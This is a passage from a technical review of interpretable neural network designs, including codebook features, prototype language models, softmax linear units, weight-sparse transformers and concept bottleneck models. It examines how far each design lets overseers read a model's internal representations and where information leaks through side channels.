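The order of the chosen codes doesn't matter, so a codebook layer has $\binom{C}{k}$ possible outputs and can carry at most

$$\log_2 \binom{C}{k}$$

bits for each token. Most of the codebooks had 10,000 codes. Choosing one of them carries up to 14 bits, choosing eight carries 91, and choosing 100 carries 804. An ordinary vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 16,384.

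The number of active codes affects the bit count much more than the size of the codebook does. With $k = 8$, doubling the codebook to 20,000 codes adds 8 bits, while doubling $k$ to 16 adds 77. Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*, express a similar intuition about sparse autoencoders, which may have millions of features.

In a summary of their work, Tamkin and colleagues write that the codebook can shrink a vector's information content more than 100-fold, usually with a loss of less than 5 percent in accuracy. The reduction is smaller in the 24-layer language model. Each layer has 16 heads, and each head has its own codebook, which compresses only 64 numbers, from 1,024 bits to 91, an 11-fold reduction. Together, the heads in a layer can still pass on 1,456 bits per token.

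A narrow channel doesn't have to be a readable one. Take the codebook with four codes again, two of them active at a time. It has six possible pairs, so a network could use it to distinguish six animals:

| Active codes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | dog |
| 1 and 3 | lobster |
| 1 and 4 | owl |
| 2 and 3 | horse |
| 2 and 4 | wasp |
| 3 and 4 | carp |

Code 1 is on for dogs, lobsters and owls, and has no meaning by itself. If each animal needed its own code, the codebook's four codes could represent only four animals. The loss therefore favours combinations whenever a network has more things to distinguish than codes, and eight codes from 10,000 allow about $2^{91}$ combinations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that networks could use combinations this way, but argue that selecting codes by cosine similarity makes elaborate ones hard to produce. This is plausible but not guaranteed.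 Setting $k$ to 1 rules out combinations within a codebook, but the network can still use one code for several unrelated things if the later layers treat them alike.

### A task with a known answer

To check what codes stand for, Tamkin and colleagues generated sequences from a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine moves at random to one of ten others. The network receives only a string of digits, so it must infer the machine's current state and which states can follow. The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on these strings and measured how often the transformers' output followed the machine's rules. The codebooks in the table have between 2,000 and 20,000 codes.

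| Codebooks | Next-digit accuracy (%) | Valid moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 96.8 |
| Attention, $k = 1$ | 46.3 | 96.4 |
| Attention and MLP, $k = 1$ | 45.3 | 63.7 |
| Attention and MLP, $k = 4$ | 46.0 | 76.3 |
| Attention and MLP, $k = 16$ | 46.3 | 91.5 |
| Attention and MLP, $k = 128$ | 46.4 | 95.8 |

The detailed analysis used the third model, which had one active code everywhere. In this setting the codebook largely undid superposition. Many of the MLP codes switched on for a single state. When such a code was on, the machine was in the matching state 97.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.5 percent for the best single neuron at the same detection rate. Other codes stood for a state plus the digit after it. There are 686 such combinations, so they could not each have had their own neuron in an MLP layer of 128.

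The network also used the codes to make its predictions. When the researchers replaced the active MLP codes with those for a different state, the predictions shifted towards that state's successors. Replacing the state-plus-digit codes made the predictions almost identical to those for the new state. Changing a single MLP layer had much less effect, because several layers held the same information. An overseer who edits or monitors one layer would miss the copies in the others.

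Valid moves fell from 97 to 64 percent, though next-digit accuracy fell by only one point. Accuracy can hide the loss because the next state is random, so even a perfect model often gets the next digit wrong. Performance recovered almost fully at $k = 128$, but the models that performed well were not the ones with clean codes. At $k = 128$, an MLP codebook can carry about 1,100 bits, more than half of what the 128 numbers it replaces could hold at 16 bits each.

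### Codebooks in language models

The language models were a one-layer model trained on children's stories (TinyStories) and a 24-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles (WikiText). The table compares them with models fine-tuned on the same text without codebooks.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, no codebook | 1.57 | 59.3 |
| Stories, attention, $k = 8$ | 1.66 | 57.9 |
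| Wikipedia, 410M weights, no codebook | 2.41 | 50.5 |
| Wikipedia, 160M weights, no codebook | 2.72 | 46.8 |
| Wikipedia, 410M, attention, $k = 8$ | 2.74 | 46.7 |
| Wikipedia, 410M, attention, $k = 64$ | 2.55 | 48.4 |
| Wikipedia, 410M, MLP, $k = 100$ | 3.03 | 42.5 |

With eight codes per head, the Wikipedia model's perplexity rose from 11.1 to 15.5, and the model did no better than an ordinary one well under half its size. It also generated text at half the speed or less.

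Some codes had recognisable meanings, such as months, names beginning with "B", or years in the 2000s. The researchers picked codes that looked meaningful, wrote text-matching rules to fit them, and measured how precisely the codes detected matching text. The codes were on average more than 30 percent more precise than the best neurons, but choosing the codes and rules this way favours the codes. Single neurons are also a weak baseline, and a linear probe would have been a better one. According to Stanford AI Lab, many codes in the larger model appear uninterpretable at a glance.

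Activating codes changed what the models wrote about. Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens in a passage, kept those that seemed to follow a topic, and activated them at every token. The table shows how often the Wikipedia model's text then mentioned the topic.

| Topic | Normal (%) | One code replaced per codebook (%) | All eight replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
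| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

These interventions are good evidence that the codes influence the output, but weaker evidence of how precisely they control it. Replacing all eight codes removes everything else that the head would have passed on, and the scoring counted keywords, so an output containing "player" or "league" counted as being about football. *Codebook Features* (2024), the conference version, adds that codes can change the gender of pronouns.

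### Unused and overloaded codes

Most of the codes in the state-machine model were never active in testing. Its first MLP layer used only 11 of its 10,000 codes, so the layer carried at most 3.5 bits per token instead of 14. The most codes used by any codebook in the network was 3,071. Starting with a smaller codebook reduced accuracy, so the extra codes seem to help during training.

*Beyond Stationarity* (2026) attributes unused codes to drift. As training changes the earlier layers, their outputs move further from the unselected codes, which stay where they are. The paper proposes transforming the whole codebook at every step so that these codes move too. The problem persists, and *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) notes that it can be especially severe in large codebooks. Counting the codes in use can also mislead. *Distributional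 Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) gives a case in which every code is in use but one accounts for nearly all the choices.

Nobody can label an unused code, because there are no examples of what activates it, but an unusual input might still select it. A monitoring program could raise an alarm whenever that happened. This is harder to do with continuous hidden states, because every new input produces numbers never seen before.

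Codes with several meanings are a more serious problem. In the state-machine model, nearly all codes in the first layer each stood for a single state, but in later layers different states increasingly shared codes. States that shared a code tended to have similar successors. These codes therefore probably represent the model's next prediction more than the current state, and a label based on the input would be wrong for them.

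Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested whether on-off features are easier to understand than continuous ones. They fitted sparse features of both kinds to an already trained language model with 135 million parameters. The on-off features matched their written descriptions better on average, but some switched on for more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. No continuous feature was active on more than 10 percent of tokens. When features were weighted by how often they were active, the continuous ones scored slightly better.

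Quirke and colleagues call the result negative and suspect that the unreadable information had moved from weak activations into these very frequent features. However, in a single run on a model with 1.7 billion weights, on-off features did better on both counts. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that a different training objective suppresses the frequent features without significantly reducing reconstruction accuracy. The effect may therefore depend on the training method. It is still a reason to check the most frequent codes first, and the story model in *Codebook Features* also had a few codes that were active extremely often.

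### What followed

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) criticises *Codebook Features* for relying mostly on qualitative evidence, altering the architecture and running slowly. Its alternative method keeps only the most relevant neurons and attention units active during training. This constraint is removed after training, so the finished network runs at normal speed, but an overseer has no guarantee about what its hidden states contain.

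Other researchers have used codebooks to analyze models that are already trained. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) fits one to the hidden states of a frozen language model. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), between 60 and 76 percent of the tokens assigned to a code shared its most common label, which is above chance but far from one meaning per code.

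Codebooks have also returned to model design, often for reasons other than oversight. The model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) averages short runs of token vectors into "concepts" and predicts the next concept from a codebook. Each prediction is a weighted mixture of codes, so codes are not simply on or off, and the concepts have no human names. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026), which is closer to oversight, compresses written reasoning into discrete codes and trains a decoder to turn them back into text. As with any strong decoder, fluent text could partly reflect patterns the decoder learned in training rather than the information in the codes.

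The largest related project is PRISM, which Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prototype Language Models*. The team comes from Harvard and Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B. PRISM has a list of learned vectors called *prototypes*, and training pulls each one towards hidden states that real text produces. One prototype, for example, responds to text ending in "San" and makes "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio" more likely to come next. PRISM is mainly meant to trace outputs to training examples, but people can also use the prototypes to read each prediction.

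PRISM compares the final hidden state $z$ with every prototype, keeps the $k$ best matches, and weights each prototype $p_i$ by its cosine similarity $a_i$. Whatever the weighted sum fails to reproduce goes into a leftover vector $r$. Multiplying by the output matrix $W$ then gives the token scores:

$$Wz = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\,Wp_i + Wr$$

Each prototype adds a fixed pattern of token scores, scaled by $a_i$, so a reader can see how much it contributed to any word. But the scores from the prototypes and the leftover $r$ always add up to $Wz$, which is what an ordinary output layer would compute. Only the loss forces information through the prototypes, by penalising a large $r$, and $r$ remains a side channel. The weights $a_i$ can carry information too. Specifying which 32 of the 16,384 prototypes are used takes about 330 bits, while 32 weights at 16 bits each can hold 512.

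Ley and colleagues measured the side channel in a model with 124 million weights trained on children's stories. With 16 active prototypes, removing the prototypes raised the loss by 8.1, while removing the leftover raised it by 0.64. They reasonably conclude that the prototypes contribute most of the model's predictive ability, but removing the leftover still nearly doubles perplexity, from 3.5 to 6.6. With 64 active prototypes, removing the leftover raised the loss by only 0.20, but the explanation became vaguer. The correct next word ranked about 43rd on average in the active prototypes' token lists, compared with fifth when only eight were active.

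The researchers compared larger PRISM models with ordinary transformers trained on the same 10 billion tokens. PRISM's perplexity was 5 to 15 percent higher, and its average score on seven standard tests ranged from 2.4 points lower to slightly higher. The best result came from a model with 1.6 billion weights that used later, improved settings. On a second data set, a PRISM model of that size needed 50 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 10 billion.

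They also tested whether prototypes are more useful than features found after training. Adjusting the weights of active prototypes to improve answers on four multiple-choice tests raised accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with 0.3 points for the same procedure with a sparse autoencoder. However, the autoencoder was probably a weak baseline, because it had trained on only 10 million tokens, a thousandth of what Quirke and colleagues typically used.

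In another test, Ley and colleagues used keywords to find 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and suppressed them during generation. A language model then rated how much sexual content the text contained on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while the model's rating of text quality barely changed. Suppression controlled the output effectively, but prototypes act only on the final token scores, so the result doesn't show whether the model still represents the topic internally. In the largest model, the 48 layers that produce the final hidden state have no prescribed code. Ley and colleagues leave adding prototypes inside those layers for future work.

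## Forcing sparsity: softmax linear units and weight-sparse transformers

Sparsity is a looser constraint than a codebook, which restricts a layer's output to sums of vectors from a list. Designers limit how many neurons can be strongly active at once, or how many connections each neuron has, and let training determine the rest. They don't specify concepts in advance, but hope each neuron or remaining connection will have one recognisable function that people can label afterwards.

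### Softmax linear units

Each neuron in a transformer's MLP adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an activation function, a fixed nonlinear formula. The usual formula treats every neuron separately. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

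The neurons' fractions add up to 1, and the neurons with the largest values get most of the total. If four neurons have the values (4, 1, 4, 1), SoLU turns them into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), nearly erasing the small values. A feature spread thinly over many neurons also loses most of its strength, so training should tend to give each feature its own neuron.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a normalisation layer after SoLU. This layer subtracts the average from a vector's numbers and rescales the result to a standard length. With it, the models performed about as well as ordinary ones of the same size. In models with 10 million to 50 billion weights, the loss was mostly within 0.01 of an ordinary model's, and total losses ranged from 1.6 to 3.

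To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of SoLU neurons passed, compared with 35 percent of ordinary ones. One neuron responded to numbers only when they were counts of people.

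The gain was smaller in the largest model, which had 64 layers: 42 percent with SoLU against 33 percent without. With only 60 neurons from each model, a gap of that size could easily be chance. SoLU also wasn't the only cause of the gains in smaller models, since a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model.

### The normalisation escape route

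The normalisation layer restored performance, but it may have done so by undoing part of what SoLU does. The table compares two equally strong features in a layer of eight neurons, one with its own neuron and the other spread over four. It leaves out the normalisation layer's learned adjustments.

| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Feature on four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Before SoLU | (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
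| After SoLU | (3.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| After normalisation | (2.6, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4) | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) |

SoLU leaves the spread-out feature only a quarter as strong as the single-neuron one, but normalisation then gives the two vectors the same length. Later layers receive the normalised vector, but the people rating neurons looked at the values before normalisation, where the spread-out feature is easy to overlook. SoLU still suppresses such a feature when a strong single-neuron feature is active at the same time, because normalisation rescales the vector as a whole.

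Elhage and colleagues found signs that this happens in practice. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before, especially among weak activations. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the effect was large.

"Softmax Linear Units" argues that SoLU makes some features easier to study but makes others that matter to the loss harder to find than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU values could get "a false sense that one understands all the features". The paper still considers SoLU an improvement, because it let the researchers understand many more features than before.

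In a note added later, Anthropic's researchers were more pessimistic about the ratings, because strong activations reveal little about what a neuron does when it is weakly active. This is particularly true in a design that tries to make strong activations easy to interpret. Anthropic's next major attempt returned to interpreting models after training. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer.

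### Exact zeros instead of small values

Rescaling can enlarge small activations but cannot restore those set to zero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and sets all but the eight most active to zero. A language model described what activated each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing.

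The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary one to reach that loss. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. That is a small penalty compared with those of most of the constraints covered so far, but the models were tiny, and the estimate may not hold for larger ones.

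The strengths of the active neurons can also carry information, as with PRISM's prototypes. The interpretability test favoured examples that activated a neuron strongly, so it would partly miss a second meaning that appears when the neuron is weakly active. The constraint also applies only to the MLPs, so attention can still write anything into the residual stream.

The model can also be used to test post-hoc methods, because its neurons are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one MLP, using the correct settings of 8,192 directions with eight active. Its closest match to each neuron's output vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47. A *transcoder*, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.71.

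### Sparse connections

Interpretable neurons let an overseer see what a network represents at some point, but not how the network computed it. A SoLU neuron still has thousands of incoming connections, and any of them might matter. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the connections sparse instead. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels (single coordinates) of the residual stream.

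The models are small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. Training starts with all the weights in use and gradually lowers the permitted number, usually over the first half of the run. The models also limit activations mildly, allowing one in four to be nonzero in most places. A table that adjusts the scores for the next token according to the current one stays dense. It bypasses the sparse network, but it is easy to read because it depends on a single token.

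Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 tasks that each require choosing between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit* (a set of neurons and channels and the connections between them) that can do the task alone. Their pruning program learns which parts to keep and freezes the others at their average values.

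Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task.

The quotation-mark circuit uses nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person might be able to trace it without knowing the task in advance.

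A circuit for closing nested lists provides better evidence of understanding. The sparse model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If that is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model miss the nesting. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

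The researchers chose these examples because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In other circuits, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. Some channels also carried information in how strongly they were active. The nesting-depth channel has separate levels for text outside a list, inside one list and inside two nested lists, so recording only whether it is active would not distinguish all three.

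### Cost and scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into those blocks. On the H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times faster than the general-purpose ones. Better software could reduce the gap, but the researchers don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

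Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks its circuits and lowers its loss, because the model has more ways to arrange its connections and each neuron has fewer of them. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they say their method is unlikely to produce a frontier model.

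### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

A small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer weight-sparse transformers on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a girl's name and "is" after a boy's. That circuit needed about 30 nodes to reach 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "she" and "he".

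Other circuits worked differently from the full model. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned a model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many circuits did this and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81 percent of the time on those sentences, so it must have been using another method.

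Normalisation is part of the problem here too. Pruning removes most of what the network writes to the residual stream, so the final normalisation layer scales up what remains. A few nodes that each contributed slightly to the right answer can then determine it by themselves. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy. Fixing the scaling improved generalisation to same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another, so normalisation isn't the only problem.

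Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values, which Drori suspects may give more faithful circuits. The failures concern pruning, not sparse training, and don't undermine the nested-list result, which Gao and colleagues confirmed in the complete model. But they make circuit size a poor measure of how well an overseer understands a model. A reply to Drori's post suggests a harder test, in which the circuit must still work whichever of the discarded nodes an adversary switches off.

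### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time instead of pruning. They recorded where this changed the model's predictions most, and a language model wrote a short rule describing those places. To pass, a rule had to apply to at most half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply could undo at most 25 percent. The table shows how many nonzero weights had a rule that passed reliably on new text.

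| Model | Weights with a reliable rule (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4 |

Sparse training clearly helps, but only 15 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model have a reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider their figures a lower bound, because the rules can test only for nearby tokens, not meaning. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter had a reliable rule. Even a perfect rule would show when a weight matters but not what it computes.

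### Sparse explanations of dense models

Since sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, small learned maps that translate hidden states between the two models at each layer. They changed the sparse model's channel that encodes the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to transfer the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

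The researchers suggest building bridged models for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. That would take less work than explaining everything a model does, but each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder, so an overseer would again rely on post-hoc reading.

It may also be possible to get sparse connections without training a model to be sparse from the start. Deleting weights from a finished model doesn't seem to be enough. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which studied no language models, found that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead approximated each weight matrix in GPT-2 Small as the product of two sparse matrices, then adjusted the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model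 they trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights, and it needed less than 1 percent as much training text.

On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained to be sparse had almost no effect or even improved its performance, while the decomposed model still depended on its circuits. But the model trained to be sparse kept about 32 percent of its weights and had no limit on activations. OpenAI's sparsest models kept about 0.1 percent of their weights, so Yan and colleagues have not tested their method against the level of sparsity that made the quotation-mark circuit so easy to read.

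## Concept bottleneck classifiers and the leakage problem

Sparse training can give a neuron or a connection a simpler function, but someone still has to identify that function afterwards. The designers of a *concept bottleneck model* instead start with a list of concepts that experts already use, such as "bone spur" or "black wings", and give each one its own number in a layer near the end of the network. The layers after it receive only those numbers. Researchers built classifiers of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested whether it could compete with modern image classifiers.

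### Two losses and three ways to train

The first part of the model, $g$, turns an input $x$ into predicted concepts, $\hat c = g(x)$. The second part, the *head* $f$, is a much smaller network that turns the concepts into a predicted label, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. Each training example needs a true label $y$ and true values $c$ for all the concepts. The loss $L_C$ measures errors in the predicted concepts, and the loss $L_Y$ measures errors in the predicted label.

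Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using the two losses. *Independent* training fits each part separately, so $g$ learns to predict the concepts and the head learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The head receives predicted concepts only when the finished model is in use. *Sequential* training fits $g$ in the same way, then trains the head on $g$'s predictions, which lets the head adapt to their errors. *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising

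$$L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x), c)$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, this is an ordinary network, because nothing ties the numbers in the middle to the concepts. As $\lambda$ grows, joint training becomes more like sequential training.

The architecture guarantees that the label depends only on the concept layer, but only $L_C$ ties the numbers there to their names.

### Birds and knee X-rays

One of the two tasks was to classify 11,788 bird photographs into 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten ratings that radiologists make, such as the size of bone spurs. The table's concept errors for the ordinary network are those of a linear probe.

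| Training | Knee grade, typical error | Knee concepts, typical error | Wrong species (%) | Wrong bird concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, it did reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that had to predict the concepts but didn't have to base its species prediction on them, and its error rate was only 16.2 percent. So training on the concept labels helped, and the loss of accuracy came from forcing the species prediction through the concepts.

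The concept layer also gave more accurate readings of the concepts than a probe on an ordinary network. This comparison somewhat favours the bottleneck models, because training adjusted all their weights to predict the concepts, while the probe could only fit directions in a network trained for something else. Even so, an overseer who knows in advance which concepts matter can read them more accurately by training the network to predict them.

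Koh and colleagues tested whether the head uses the concepts by simulating an expert who replaces predicted concepts with their true values. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, although a large improvement required several. Independent models benefited most, because their heads had learned from true values.

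The bird results overstate the benefit of correcting concepts. The original labels were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the same concept labels by majority vote. Each correction therefore gives the model information about what is typical of the right species, even if the bird in the photograph looks different.

In one X-ray model trained jointly with $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The model's head must have relied on something in the concept scores other than the concepts.

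### How a correct concept can reveal the species

Suppose a model has to tell ducks from hawks, which are equally common in its data, and its only concept is "has wings". All the birds have wings, so a head that received the true concept could do no better than chance. Now suppose $g$ gives every duck a score $\hat c$ of 0.91 and every hawk a score of 0.93. An overseer who reads the concept sees "yes" for both, which is correct. But the head can calculate $1000(\hat c - 0.92)$, which is −10 for a duck and +10 for a hawk. After a sigmoid converts this value to a probability, the head identifies the species with more than 99.99 percent confidence.

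Training strongly favors this solution. The concept loss for a duck is $-\log 0.91 = 0.094$, compared with 0.073 if ducks also scored 0.93. Averaged over all the birds, the difference adds about 0.01 to the concept loss, while the label loss falls from 0.69, the loss for guessing between two species, to almost zero. Raising $\lambda$ increases the penalty for the gap between the scores, but the network can still separate the species with a narrower gap that the head magnifies more.

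*Leakage* is information that a concept variable carries beyond what its label indicates. It also explains how a correct intervention can reduce accuracy. If an overseer changes the score to exactly 1, which is the correct value for every bird here, the head computes 80 for each one and classifies them all as hawks. Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent.

The trick works only with a *soft* concept, which reaches the head as a continuous score. A *hard* concept is first rounded to 0 or 1, so the head would receive 1 for both species and could not distinguish them.

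### Leakage in trained models

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, returned to the knee X-rays and trained models with only one concept each. With joint training, each of the ten concepts seemed nearly sufficient by itself, with a typical error between 0.44 and 0.50, against 0.42 for a joint model with all ten. For the tenth concept, the joint model's error was 0.44, while a head given the concept's true value had an error of 0.80, so most of the joint model's information about the grade must have come from leakage. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to those of heads given the true concepts.

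Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training isn't safe from leakage, even though $g$ never sees the label. They trained a sequential model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so the head should have been right 50 percent of the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

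The reason is that a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and the scores preserve those differences even when they are all low. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation in the images, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86 percent accuracy. Sequential training removes the incentive to put extra information in the scores, but some gets there anyway, and the head learns to use it. An independent head is less able to do this because its training data contains no fractional scores.

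Leakage becomes worse when the concept list is incomplete. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties held, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two agree half the time, which determines the label, and the rest of the time a model can only guess, so knowing their true values gives 75 percent accuracy. Jointly trained models often exceeded 90 percent because each of the two concept scores also contained information about the third property. The researchers tried adding an unlabelled unit to hold the missing information, but it didn't reliably capture the third property. Making the concept scores uncorrelated didn't prevent leakage either, since uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other.

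A model can also predict a concept correctly from the wrong parts of an image. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influences an output, to check which parts the bird models relied on. The wing-pattern prediction depended on the whole bird in both independent and joint models. The researchers warn that saliency maps may not be suited to this purpose, but the result would make sense given how the bird data was labelled. If all birds of a species share the same concept labels, a network can recognise the species from any part of the bird and then output the wing pattern assigned to that species.

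### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy misses leakage entirely in the duck and hawk example. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two measures based on mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which is the amount that knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. The first is *concepts-task leakage*, the extra information that a concept score carries about the label:

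$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label, which is 1 bit for ducks and hawks. The score removes all of it and the true concept removes none, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

The second measure, *interconcept leakage*, compares how much two concept scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do. To make different pairs comparable, it first scales the mutual information by the uncertainty of the two variables:

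$$R(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

The leakage between concepts $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; R(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - R(c_i, c_j)\right)$$

Subtracting the second term matters because real concepts are often related. Black wings and a black tail tend to go together, and a model that reflects this isn't leaking.

Parisini and colleagues compared two models that were trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes and differed only in $\lambda$. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers set all the concepts to exactly 0 or 1, the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ was unaffected, but the one with $\lambda = 0.01$ lost 67 percentage points of accuracy. The leakage scores distinguished the two models, although their original accuracy was identical. Across eight data sets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the accuracy lost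 in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Independent models with hard concepts scored about zero on both measures.

Increasing $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when the concept list was incomplete, and in 7 of 9 when the head was too simple for the task. The second result is a problem for designers, who often choose a linear head because people can read its weights. If the label doesn't depend linearly on the concepts, training tends to distort the concept scores so that a linear head can predict the label from them.

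Both measures assess one concept or one pair at a time, so they could miss information found only in larger combinations. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead defines leakage over the whole layer, as the information that the soft scores add about the label once the hard concepts are known. This definition covers combinations, but it automatically makes leakage zero for hard concepts.

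### Why the usual objective creates no bottleneck

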